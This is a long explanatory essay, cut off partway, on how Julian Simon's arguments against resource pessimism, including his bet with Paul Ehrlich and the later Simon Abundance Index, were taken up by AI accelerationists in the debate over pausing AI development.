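# From Julian Simon to AI accelerationism: how the case against resource pessimism was applied to artificial intelligence

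## The population debate and the AI debate

Cornucopianism is the view that human ingenuity keeps making resources more plentiful, so population and economic growth need not end in scarcity. Its best-known defender was the American economist Julian Simon, who argued in a 1981 book that people are "the ultimate resource" because their skill and imagination turn everything else into resources. He was arguing against biologists and environmentalists who expected a growing population to run short of food, fuel and metals. Since 2023, parts of his argument have reappeared in a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and they want companies or governments to slow or stop it. Their opponents often cite the population debate as a reason not to believe them, and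 one of the most prominent, the investor Marc Andreessen, invokes Simon by name.

### The dispute over population

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies and helped establish the idea of co-evolution, in which interacting species spur one another's evolution. In 1968 he published *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife, Anne. "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," he declared in the prologue. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He wanted the United States to control its own population through incentives and penalties, and by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Ronald Bailey quotes both passages in *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*,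 a hostile obituary in the American libertarian magazine Reason.

Ehrlich was a campaigner as much as an author. Nater (2026), in *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*, recalls that he co-founded the pressure group Zero Population Growth the year the book was published. He also became a regular guest on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*. In 1974 he predicted that mankind would enter "a genuine age of scarcity" before 1985.

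*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) was a more careful book. It was the work of a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the Club of Rome, an informal circle of scientists, officials and industrialists. The team built a computer model of the world in which population, food production, industry, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources all affected one another. They were worried about exponential growth, because a quantity that rises by a fixed percentage each year adds more every year than the year before, and so can reach a ceiling with little warning. They concluded that if the trends of the day continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in both population and industrial capacity. They also concluded that people could change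 the trends and settle into a stable equilibrium, with better chances the sooner they started. According to Dartmouth Library, the book has sold more than 10 million copies in 28 languages.

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* forecast mass famine in the 1970s and said that it was too late to prevent it. *The Limits to Growth* gave a conditional warning that runs to 2072, so it is too early to call its main conclusion a failed prophecy.

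Early in his career, Simon shared Ehrlich's pessimism about population growth, according to David Henderson's biography of him for Econlib, an online economics library. Henderson writes that Simon changed his mind after reading two economists who had found that the cost of producing minerals fell steadily between 1890 and 1957. Simon made his own case in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) and expanded it in *The Ultimate Resource 2* (1996).

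Simon's forecast was nearly the opposite of Ehrlich's. He expected food, energy and raw materials to keep getting cheaper and people to live longer in cleaner surroundings, and he saw no point at which the improvement had to stop. He accepted that extra people cause shortages, but argued that shortages raise prices, that high prices lead people to look for new supplies and substitutes, and that what they find leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. He thought this works well only where people have economic liberty and secure property. He offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that just about any trend in human welfare would improve.

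In the conclusion to *The Ultimate Resource*, however, Simon also allowed that "war or some new pollution may do us all in". His optimism covered most of the economic trends he had checked, and he guaranteed nothing beyond them. That reservation matters for how later writers used his argument, because a catastrophe caused by AI would presumably be more like a war or a new pollutant than a copper shortage.

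Events supported Simon's view on food and mortality. According to Bailey, the world's population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion today, while the annual death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8 in 2023. Ehrlich also lost a ten-year bet with Simon on the prices of five metals. This did little harm to Ehrlich's standing as a biologist. In 1990, the year he paid Simon, he won both a MacArthur Fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields the Nobel prizes don't cover.

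Simon died in 1998 and Ehrlich on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Ehrlich's obituarists still disagreed about him. Bailey considered him a false prophet who embraced every prediction of doom. In Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), his colleagues remembered him as a great scientist and a great advocate. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), on the geographer Danny Dorling's website, credits him with alerting the public to real problems, but adds that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies abroad. If that is right, his warnings caused harm as well as being wrong about the famines.

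### The dispute over AI

The debate over AI took its present shape in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, at the time its most capable large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text). On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up, published an open letter. More than 1,100 people had signed it by the time Fortune (2023) covered it a week later, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures.

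The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the companies would not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make advanced systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter cited machine-made propaganda, the loss of jobs, and the possibility of nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us. It listed human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for holding a technology back.

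The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) stresses that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already in use. But the signatories also laid down a general rule that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. This is a version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a possibly dangerous activity should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. Unlike the six-month pause, the rule has no end date, and much of the later argument has been about the rule more than the pause.

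Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter did not go nearly far enough. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and critics have since compared him with Ehrlich. In an essay for TIME on 29 March he called for shutting down AI development entirely, and for destroying rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary. He argued mainly that humanity normally learns by failing and trying again, but that the first serious failure with an AI much more capable than people would leave nobody to try again. He has not softened his position. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a New York Times profile, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him. The Future of Life Institute moved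 in the same direction that year. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Some of the opposition was older than the letter. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wants to speed up technology and markets, especially AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that several people replied by asking what it was. An early statement of its ideas, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, combines thermodynamics with a defence of free markets. It argues that society is too complicated for anyone to steer from the top, so when a new technology appears, people should find out through competition what it is good for.

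Andreessen, who runs a venture-capital firm, brought the cause money and a much larger audience. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported him saying that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In October he adopted an existing label, techno-optimism, for the view that technology and markets can solve every material problem. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

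Bailey gave a cooler reply three years before he wrote Ehrlich's obituary. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) argued that people are terrible at foresight, especially at foreseeing apocalypses, so nobody can meet a rule that requires confidence in advance. He preferred trial and error. Both he and the letter quoted OpenAI's published plans in support. The letter cited a passage about independent review and limits on the growth of computing power, and said that the time for both had come. Bailey quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining that the company releases weaker systems first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Bailey's method works if mistakes with weak systems teach people how to handle strong ones. Yudkowsky fears that the lessons won't carry over. The two are at least arguing about the same question, and the failure of past prophecies does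 not settle which of them is right.

The leading laboratories did not pause, and the two sides are now arguing about systems far more capable than GPT-4. As of December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and it writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

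### Accelerationists and two kinds of sceptic

People can reject a pause for different reasons. AI accelerationists think people should develop AI as fast as possible, which is a view about policy. AI-risk sceptics think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which is a view about probability. AI-capability sceptics doubt that AI will soon match or exceed human abilities across the board. People probably confuse these groups because anyone in them is likely to refuse to sign a pause letter. But a person can hold one of these views without the others, and most of the people above hold only some of them.

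Andreessen is an accelerationist and an AI-risk sceptic, but not at all a capability sceptic, since he expects an "intelligence takeoff". Bailey doubts that AI will be catastrophic but doesn't favour speed; he praised OpenAI for moving cautiously, and wrote as if software that can truly think were on its way. Some accelerationists don't need to doubt the risk to favour speed. The e/acc notes disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life, and their contributors include self-described post-humanists who think intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. Someone with those values could believe that machines will displace humanity and still want them sooner.

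People who doubt AI's capabilities can still worry about it. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others compared language models to parrots that string words together without understanding them, but considered them dangerous because of the biased and misleading text the models produce. The pause letter's drafters cited this paper, among other research, in support of the phrase "profound risks".

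The distinction affects what counts as evidence. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be evidence against capability scepticism, and accelerationists would see it as an early sign of larger benefits to come. What it meant for AI-risk sceptics would depend on why they were sceptical. The proof would undermine the view that AI is safe because it is weak, but it would not undermine trust in people to notice and repair mistakes, though later evidence might.

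### The premises

Simon's case against the forecasters of scarcity contains four premises that recur in writing on AI. A person can accept some and reject others.

1. Forecasts of ruin have a record of failure. Simon thought that events had entirely falsified the doomsayers' beliefs, and Bailey begins his case against the pause with failed prophets, Ehrlich among them.
2. Minds produce the ideas that solve problems, and more of them is good. Simon was talking about human beings. Andreessen repeats the point about people and extends his hopes to machine intelligence.
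3. Free institutions correct errors in time. Many of those who look for a solution fail, in Simon's account, but they fail at their own expense and somebody eventually succeeds. Yudkowsky's objection is aimed at the words "in time".
4. Restraint costs more than it saves. Simon complained that false prophecies of doom do harm, and that government control of prices and quantities blocks the adjustments that would have ended a shortage. Andreessen counts the cost of delay in deaths.

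Some writers on AI add a fifth premise, that AI lacks the power or the motive to take over. Andreessen, for example, maintains that AI has no goals and does not want to kill people. Simon did not need this premise because nobody in the population debate thought that resources such as copper had motives.

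## Simon's argument and the evidence for it

Simon thought that shortages make resources plentiful, a claim he admitted was counter-intuitive. Past prices of metals, fuel and food mostly support him. But luck played a large part in his winning the bet with Ehrlich, the most famous piece of evidence, and the index that his followers now publish cannot show that population growth causes abundance.

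### How a shortage leads to plenty

In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, a chapter he drafted in 1994 for the second edition of his book, Simon gives the theory as a sequence of events. With copper as the example, it runs like this:

1. Population grows or people get richer, so they want more copper.
2. Existing mines cannot supply much more at once, so copper becomes scarcer and its price rises.
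3. The high price makes it worth somebody's while to look for new deposits, better methods of extraction, or substitutes.
4. Many of the people who look find nothing, and they lose their own money.
5. In a free society, somebody eventually succeeds.
6. Copper, or whatever now does copper's job, ends up cheaper than it was at the start.

Most economists would accept that high prices bring forth new supplies. The last step of Simon's argument is more unusual, because he expected the price to fall below its old level rather than just return to it. His reason, given in *The Ultimate Resource*, was that people who have had to find more of something usually keep the ability to find it, and that their discoveries benefit many others. *Humankind and the Infinite Resource Base* (Tupy, 2026) gives a more recent example. Marian Tupy, one of Simon's main successors, is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute,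 a libertarian think tank in Washington. He recalls that by the 1970s American oil fields were running out under traditional drilling methods. Entrepreneurs later developed fracking, which reaches oil that used to cost too much to extract, and the United States is again the world's largest producer.

According to Simon, a larger population helps because it increases both the demand that prompts a search for solutions and the number of people who might find one. He uses a version of Robinson Crusoe to show when the benefits arrive. Alpha Crusoe lives alone on an island until Gamma arrives and wants copper too. Alpha now has to work harder to get copper, and Alpha's child, Beta, would probably also have been better off if Gamma had never come. Only later generations gain, so the people harmed by a shortage may not live to see the benefits. Simon was claiming that population growth is good for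 humanity in the long run, even if it is bad for many of the people alive at the time.

Simon also tended to treat two claims as one. He wrote that a resource ends up cheaper than it was before the shortage, which anyone can check against price records. He also wrote that people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. That is much harder to check, because it depends on what inventors would have done without the shortage. They might have made the same discovery a few years later, or spent the time on something more useful. Nearly all the evidence that Simon and his followers offer, including the bet, is about prices before and after.

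To the objection that everyone searching for solutions might one day fail, Simon replied that research is, overall, about as predictable as dairy farming. Nobody can prove that capital, labour and milk will go on producing cheese, but everyone relies on it, and companies pay engineers because they usually get results. He accepted that repeated efforts on the same problem bring diminishing returns, but he thought that new kinds of technology restart the process. He also saw a "built-in insurance policy", since a resource that becomes scarcer is itself an unsolved problem and attracts people to work on it. He limited his argument to the material inputs of the economy. He did not expect biologists to make anyone immortal, and he denied that every problem can be solved in the form in which people first meet it.

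### Why Simon called resources infinite

Simon's most provocative claim was that natural resources are not finite. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity, so he thought the quantity that mattered was the total services they could ever get from it, rather than the number of copper atoms in the Earth. That total depends on how efficiently people will use copper, how often they will recycle it, what other materials could do the same jobs, and whether anyone will ever mine other planets. Nobody knows these things, and in an article for the Cato Institute, Simon concluded that nobody can even construct a working definition of the total. He compared it to the number of points in a one-inch line, which nobody can count.

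Simon's comparison of resources to a one-inch line helps him less than he seems to have thought. The line contains more points than anyone could count, but it is still only an inch long, and a limit on resources may likewise exist even if nobody can state it. Simon's refusal to concede a limit was partly tactical. Well-wishers advised him to "admit" that the planet's capacities are limited, so as not to lose credibility. He answered that as soon as he admitted that there were only seven billion years of energy left, some doomsayer would calculate backward and find that next year's supply was finite too. In *The Ultimate Resource* he goes further, saying that no scientific test can settle whether it is better to think of resources as a closed or an open system. It seems fair, then, to treat "infinite" as a way of looking at resources, and to judge Simon on his forecast that they would keep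 getting cheaper.

Simon held that people can grow or replace practically everything except energy. For energy he relied on nuclear fission, which he believed could meet the world's needs at a constant or falling cost forever.

The same view of resources explains why Simon distrusted engineers' forecasts, which he discusses in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, the second chapter of the book. The most common method divides a mineral's known reserves by annual use to estimate how many years the mineral will last. But mining companies look for new deposits only when it is profitable, so known reserves resemble the stock on a shop's shelves, which a manager can use to decide when to reorder but not to judge how much the suppliers could deliver. Simon cites figures for the United States, which in 1934 had enough lead in reserve for 15 to 20 years of production. In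 1974, some twenty years after the lead should have run out, it had enough for 87 years. Over the same period, zinc reserves went from 15–20 years to 61, and copper reserves from 40 years to 57.

Forecasters go wrong if they count only what is worth extracting at today's price with today's methods. A small rise in price can make a lot of low-grade ore profitable. Simon compared assuming that technology will stand still to forecasting twentieth-century copper output from eighteenth-century picks and shovels. By his account, Dennis Meadows of *The Limits to Growth* expected the world's aluminium to last 49 years at most. Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, and Simon complained that Meadows had counted only the high-grade ore.

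This is a strong criticism of reserve counts, but it is not yet a reason to trust Simon's alternative, which was to take the longest available series of prices and assume that the trend would continue. Simon considered it an advantage that his method needs only this one large assumption.

### What the argument depends on

Simon knew that no one should rely on a trend without an explanation for it, and he offered one in *The Grand Theory*, another chapter of the same book. He borrowed it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that societies inherit the rules and habits that helped earlier societies survive. Simon reasoned that people must, on balance, create more than they use up, because otherwise they would have died out long ago.

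This argument has a weakness. Any society that can look back on its history has survived, however close it came to disaster, so survival alone is weak evidence about the odds next time. Simon partly saw the difficulty. In his summary of Hayek, he wrote that inherited rules can be expected to work "where conditions are not too different from the past". He thought it reasonable to ask whether something had changed, as it once did for the dinosaurs, and he listed nuclear destruction and the failure of a single all-important crop among the things that people feared. He was confident that nothing relevant had changed in the supply of resources, but he was less confident about pollution. Laws against it were recent, and he wrote that there was room to wonder whether people had yet developed reliable ways of dealing with it.

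Simon's argument also depends on supply having time to respond to demand. He conceded that supply can hardly respond at all to a sudden jump in demand. This did not worry him about population growth, because population changes slowly and children don't use many raw materials until years after they are born. He thought a mineral shortage would also develop slowly enough for people to change their policies, and that even a bad one would threaten neither lives nor living standards. He therefore saw little reason to be cautious about running out of minerals. But he referred readers who worried about small chances of disaster to his chapters on nuclear energy and on pollution, and said that risk was "more crucial to the argument" about pollution. Anyone who applies Simon's reasoning to a sudden or deadly problem needs an additional argument, because he was relaxed about mineral shortages on the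 grounds that they would develop slowly and would not threaten lives.

The next condition is economic freedom. Inventors need to be able to profit from what they find, and prices need to be free to rise so that people know when a search is worthwhile. The free-market energy blog MasterResource points out that Simon gave institutions more weight in 1996 than he had in 1981. His most striking evidence was a comparison of North and South Korea, East and West Germany, and China and Taiwan. Each pair began the 1950s with the same culture and the same rate of population growth, but the countries with controlled economies then did far worse. This is good evidence that freedom matters, but it weakens the case for crediting population. Simon himself said that the political system in these countries left nothing for population change to explain.

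Finally, he wanted rules under which "each pays the full price" of the costs that his or her activities impose on other people. This condition gets less attention than freedom, but the sequence depends on it. If a smelter can dump its waste in a river for free, the price of copper does not include the damage, and nobody has a reason to look for a cleaner method. The condition also lets a society tolerate failure. Simon's unsuccessful inventors fail "at cost to themselves", so a society can let them all try until one succeeds, which it could not do if each failure ruined the neighbours. Simon accepted that governments must sometimes act to prevent short-run disasters and to stop people from using up public goods without paying for them, but he thought people ask for this far too often.

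### The bet with Ehrlich

Simon liked to bet on his forecasts. Desrochers and Geloso (2023) quote his challenge to Ehrlich, in which he offered to stake $10,000, in separate transactions of $1,000 or $100, on his belief that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. He let Ehrlich choose the materials, but excluded those whose prices governments controlled, as his theory required, and set a minimum period of one year.

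Ehrlich accepted. With two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, he chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. According to Our World in Data, they put $200 on each metal, for a total of $1,000. The two men agreed that Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it cost less, so neither had to buy any metal.

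Ehrlich lost, and in October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07. *The Most Important Check in Economics*, published by Human Progress, the website that Tupy edits, reports that the price of the basket rose only from $1,000 to $1,004 over the decade, while inflation was 57 percent. A basket that had kept up with inflation would have cost about $1,570, so the real price fell by about 36 percent, not the 57.6 percent that the cheque might suggest. The shortfall of about $566 is roughly ten dollars less than Ehrlich paid, a difference that a slightly higher inflation figure would account for. The world's population had meanwhile grown by about 850 million.

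Simon had taken the riskier side of the bet. Ehrlich could lose no more than the metals' entire value, but prices can rise without limit, so Simon's possible loss had no ceiling. Investors call this kind of position a short sale, and Emmett and Grabowski analyse the bet as one in *Better lucky than good*. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022), they say Simon should have bet against as many resources as possible. A wide basket will probably follow the general trend, whereas any five metals might go against it by chance. Simon seems to have understood that he was gambling, since his biographer Henderson writes on Econlib that he always admitted he could lose.

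Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested how lucky Simon was by working out who would have won the same bet in other years. They simulated a ten-year bet starting in each year from 1900 to 1998, with equal amounts of money on each of the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, and his average return would have been 12.8 percent. Simon might have objected that ten years is too short for his theory, but Ehrlich would also have won 59.5 percent of the 25-year bets. The decade that the two men actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich in the whole record.

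These percentages look more precise than they are. The bets overlap, so a single commodity boom gives Ehrlich a run of wins, and at most ten of the 99 bets cover entirely separate decades. Six wins out of ten could easily happen by chance. The data also end in 2008, after a steep rise in commodity prices, and Kiel and colleagues note that the ten years to 2008 produced the highest return of any. Simon had objected to a similar problem in the work of the economist Margaret Slade, who in 1982 fitted curves to prices that ended in 1978 and concluded that minerals were becoming scarcer. He replied that the same analysis with data up to 1993, and with earlier data where available, would have shown the opposite. The start date matters just as much. Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* describes a rerun by the investor Paul Kedrosky, in which Simon wins all but two of the bets that begin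 between 1980 and 1993, and Ehrlich wins those that begin later. Kedrosky concluded that Simon was "right but fairly lucky".

Ehrlich could win most of the bets even if Simon was right about the century. Suppose a basket's price rises by 50 percent in one decade and falls by 40 percent in the next. Ehrlich gains more on the first bet than he loses on the second, but the basket ends up 10 percent cheaper. Something like this may have happened. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, cited by Kiel and colleagues, found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, and also a single bet on the whole century. According to Econlib, the US Geological Survey's composite index of mineral prices fell from 185 in 1905 to 100 in 2000, though individual minerals varied a good deal. The real price of lead fell by more than half, copper fluctuated wildly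 with no upward trend, and iron ore rose for most of the century, then returned to its level before the Second World War.

The century of price data is much better evidence than the bet. It is strong evidence against Ehrlich, who expected the cost of minerals to rise steeply as a growing population used them up. Simon wrote of a long-run decrease in the prices of all raw materials, and the data support him only moderately because, after inflation, some prices fell a long way while others mostly fluctuated.

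Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects to any use of prices to measure scarcity, arguing that they reflect how scarce one type of resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are in absolute terms. If so, tin could get cheaper while the world was running down its stocks of everything. Simon would presumably have answered that nobody can define the absolute stock, and that buyers care about how much they have to give up to get what they want. That seems right for a metal that has substitutes and a market, but less convincing for things that nobody owns or sells, such as clean air, because they have no price that could rise as they became scarce. Simon tried to close this gap with his rule about paying the full cost.

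Simon and Ehrlich never bet again. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that Simon proposed another, larger wager. In 1995 Ehrlich and the atmospheric scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he turned them all down. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* explains that he refused because the bets weren't really about human well-being. This was consistent with his standing offer, which covered only trends in human welfare, though critics said he had lost his nerve.

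### Time prices

Tupy and the economist Gale Pooley, who wrote the 2022 book *Superabundance* together, answered the charge that Simon had been lucky by measuring the same metals in time prices. The time price of a good is the number of hours someone must work to buy it, or its money price divided by hourly income. Both figures come from the same year, so they don't need to be corrected for inflation. The approach has some basis in Simon's work, since he often compared raw material prices with wages, although he and Ehrlich settled their bet in dollars.

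Tupy explains the method with the price of butter in Australia and the wages of an electrician.

| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 500 g of butter | $0.63 | $5.40 |
| Electrician's hourly wage | $3.05 | $59.20 |
| Time price | 12.4 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The money price of butter rose 757 percent between 1973 and 2023, but the working time needed to buy 500 grams fell about 56 percent, from 12.4 minutes to 5.5. Dividing the old time price by the new one gives 2.26, so the work that bought 500 grams in 1973 bought about 1.13 kilograms in 2023, a 126 percent gain in abundance.

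Most of the gain came from higher pay, not cheaper butter. Tupy calculates that 63 cents in 1973 was worth about $7 in 2023, so butter at $5.40 was 23 percent cheaper after inflation. That alone would have let the electrician buy about 1.3 times as much. His wage also rose to about 1.75 times its 1973 level after inflation, and 1.3 multiplied by 1.75 gives roughly the 2.26 above. Another of Tupy's examples shows the effect of wages more clearly. In the state of Victoria, flour became 2,000 percent more abundant relative to women's wages but only 1,300 percent more abundant relative to men's, because women's wages rose faster.

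Time prices are a legitimate measure, and for some purposes the better one. Whether people can afford butter, for example, depends on their wages as well as its price. But a resource's time price can fall because workers have become more productive at everything else, even if the resource hasn't become easier to produce relative to other things. Tupy acknowledges that a good can become more expensive after adjusting for inflation while becoming cheaper relative to wages.

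Simon's supporters and Kiel can both be right about the metals, largely because they use different measures. *Luck or insight?*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, summarises Pooley and Tupy's result. Since 1900, the basket of five metals has become more abundant by an average of 1.75 percent a year, measured by the labour time needed to buy it, which would compound to about eight times over 120 years. Kiel and colleagues asked how often the metals would have become more expensive after inflation. If a metal's real price rose by 0.2 percent a year while real wages rose by 2 percent, Ehrlich would win every bet on it, but it would also become more abundant every year by Pooley and Tupy's measure. Pooley and Tupy have good evidence that metals became much more affordable, but they have not shown that Simon would have won most bets on the terms he accepted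 in 1980.

Some things did become less affordable in Australia. Tupy finds that over 50 years fuel became 3 percent less abundant for the electrician, and that bread and cigarettes also became less affordable. Since 1997 the same has been true of housing, health care and education. He attributes the cost of housing to planning restrictions and suspects that subsidies have pushed up the others, which would fit Simon's condition about economic freedom. He may be right, especially about housing. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory if every fall in price is credited to human ingenuity and government interference is blamed for every rise. Tupy also mentions an explanation that doesn't involve government. In services such as teaching, productivity grows slowly, but employers still have to match the wages people could earn elsewhere.

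### The Simon Abundance Index

Pooley and Tupy combine their time prices into an index they named after Simon. Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) covers 50 basic commodities from 1980 to 2025, using data from 42 countries with about two-thirds of the world's people. The index rose from 100 in 1980 to 636.4 in 2025. Human Progress reports that for every 1 percent increase in population, global resource abundance increased by 6.31 percent.

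The index does multiply personal abundance by population. Time prices fell by an average of 70.9 percent, so that an hour's work in 2025 bought 3.44 times as much as it had in 1980. The world's population grew from 4.44 billion to 8.21 billion, or 1.85 times. The calculation is:

index = 100 × population ratio × personal abundance ratio = 100 × 1.85 × 3.44 = 636.4

The index rests on a reasonable idea. Tupy and Pooley picture the world's resources as a pizza, where the size of a slice is personal abundance and the number of slices is population. If the pizza had been a fixed size, as many people feared in the 1970s, an 85 percent rise in population would have shrunk everyone's slice by 46 percent and left the index at 100. Instead, the index rose more than sixfold, which is impressive evidence against a fixed supply of resources.

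The index is not evidence that population growth makes people better off, because population growth raises it by definition. If an hour's work had bought the same amount in 2025 as in 1980, the index would still have risen to 185, which Human Progress would interpret as the Earth being 85 percent more abundant. The index would have risen even if an hour's work had bought less, as long as it bought more than 54 percent of what it did in 1980. Pooley and Tupy's claim that resources are growing faster than population, which they call superabundance, amounts to the claim that the average person can buy more with an hour's work. That is true and important, but the 3.44 figure is a more direct measure of it.

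The figure of 6.31 percent is worse, because it sounds like an estimate of how much extra people add to abundance, when it is just the 536.4 percent rise in the index divided by the 85 percent rise in population. If personal abundance had risen by the same amount but population had grown by just 10 percent, the index would have reached 378, and the same division would have given nearly 28 percent more abundance for each 1 percent of population growth. A measure of the benefits of population growth should not more than quadruple when the population grows much less.

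In the conclusion of its 2026 report, Human Progress itself confuses total abundance with abundance per person. It describes the planet as more than six times better supplied "per capita" than in 1980, but the figure per person is 3.44. The index peaked at 700.8 in 2020 and was still 9 percent lower in 2025. Since the population grew over those five years, the amount that an hour's work could buy must have fallen by more than 9 percent. Human Progress attributes the decline to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and treats it as the kind of setback that Simon expected, which it may well be. There is little independent scrutiny of the index, and an economist answering a question in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?* noted a general lack of peer-reviewed work on it.

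Testing whether population growth causes abundance would require comparing places or periods that differed in population growth but were otherwise similar. A single series for the whole world cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of wages, trade and knowledge, because all of them rose together. Tupy agrees that a large population is not enough. He points out that China had the world's largest population for most of the past 2,500 years, but its people stayed poor until the government freed up the economy in the late 1970s. Simon's own claim was also more cautious than the one based on the index. He observed that the costs of minerals had fallen faster in recent centuries, when there were more people, but wrote that this was "not conclusive evidence" that a bigger population lowers costs. He added that higher incomes and a larger stock of existing knowledge had also helped.

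## How Simon's argument reached writers on AI

Simon died in 1998, 25 years before the pause letter, so the people who now use his argument against AI pessimists had to get it from his books or from someone who had read them. Much of this is on record because his admirers often name him. It is reasonable to infer influence when a writer cites Simon, recommends his book or thanks him. Similar reasoning alone may not reflect his influence, since many free-market economists trust prices and distrust predictions of doom independently of Simon. By that test, his influence on today's writers about progress is well documented, but the evidence that he influenced the case for speeding up AI is much thinner.

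### The Extropians

The earliest clear link between Simon and enthusiasts for machine intelligence is a reading list from the Extropians, a 1990s movement that wanted technology to expand human life, intelligence and resources without limit. In *The Extropian Principles*, the movement's president, Max More (1996), picked out ten books that would introduce a newcomer to its outlook. They included Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, which is about the future of robot and human intelligence.

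Parts of More's text read like a summary of Simon. More wrote that resource limits "are not immutable" and complained about environmentalists who issue "irresponsible doomsday predictions". He also thought market prices encourage conservation, substitution and innovation, so nobody needs to restrain growth. But More wanted things that Simon had shown no interest in. He expected AI and other technologies to speed up a transformation of human life, and hoped people would eventually merge with their machines and become "posthuman".

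More does not credit Simon for the passage on prices, and he may well have got it from Hayek, whom The Observer names among the movement's sources. He also warned that a place on the list did not imply full agreement. But he still recommended Simon's work the next year. His draft of a new version, *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997), replaced Simon's book with its second edition and kept *The Resourceful Earth*, which Simon had edited with the futurist Herman Kahn, among the further recommendations. More promised to include nothing in the final version that he had not read. All ten of his main recommendations also appear in a "starter" list on the website Nanotechnology Now.

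In the same message, More said he had no good book on AI and asked for suggestions. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), whom critics would later call the Ehrlich of AI, recommended Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a basic introduction. An encyclopedia entry on doc.surf names several other members of the Extropians' email list, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became the best-known forecaster of accelerating technology, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became one of the best-known writers on existential risk.

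That exchange does not show that Yudkowsky had read Simon. But people on both sides of the AI debate came out of a forum whose president was telling everyone to read *The Ultimate Resource*, so accelerationists and those who fear AI cannot be neatly traced to Simon's readers and Ehrlich's readers respectively. More himself favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", provided that caution did not turn into stagnation, which made him more careful than some of his successors.

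### Wired and the Doomslayer

In February 1997 the technology magazine Wired published "The Doomslayer", a profile of Simon by Ed Regis. Regis already knew the Extropians. He had written the article "Meet the Extropians" in 1994, and his book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* was on More's list of ten, next to Simon's. He may have discovered Simon through them, but this is a guess.

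The fullest account of the profile comes from a critic, Dave Karpf, a former environmental activist who has read through Wired's back issues. According to Karpf, Regis began with what he called "The Litany", a list of familiar complaints that resources are running out and the air and water are getting worse, and then declared every item false. Regis presented Simon as a hero who had defied conventional wisdom and won.

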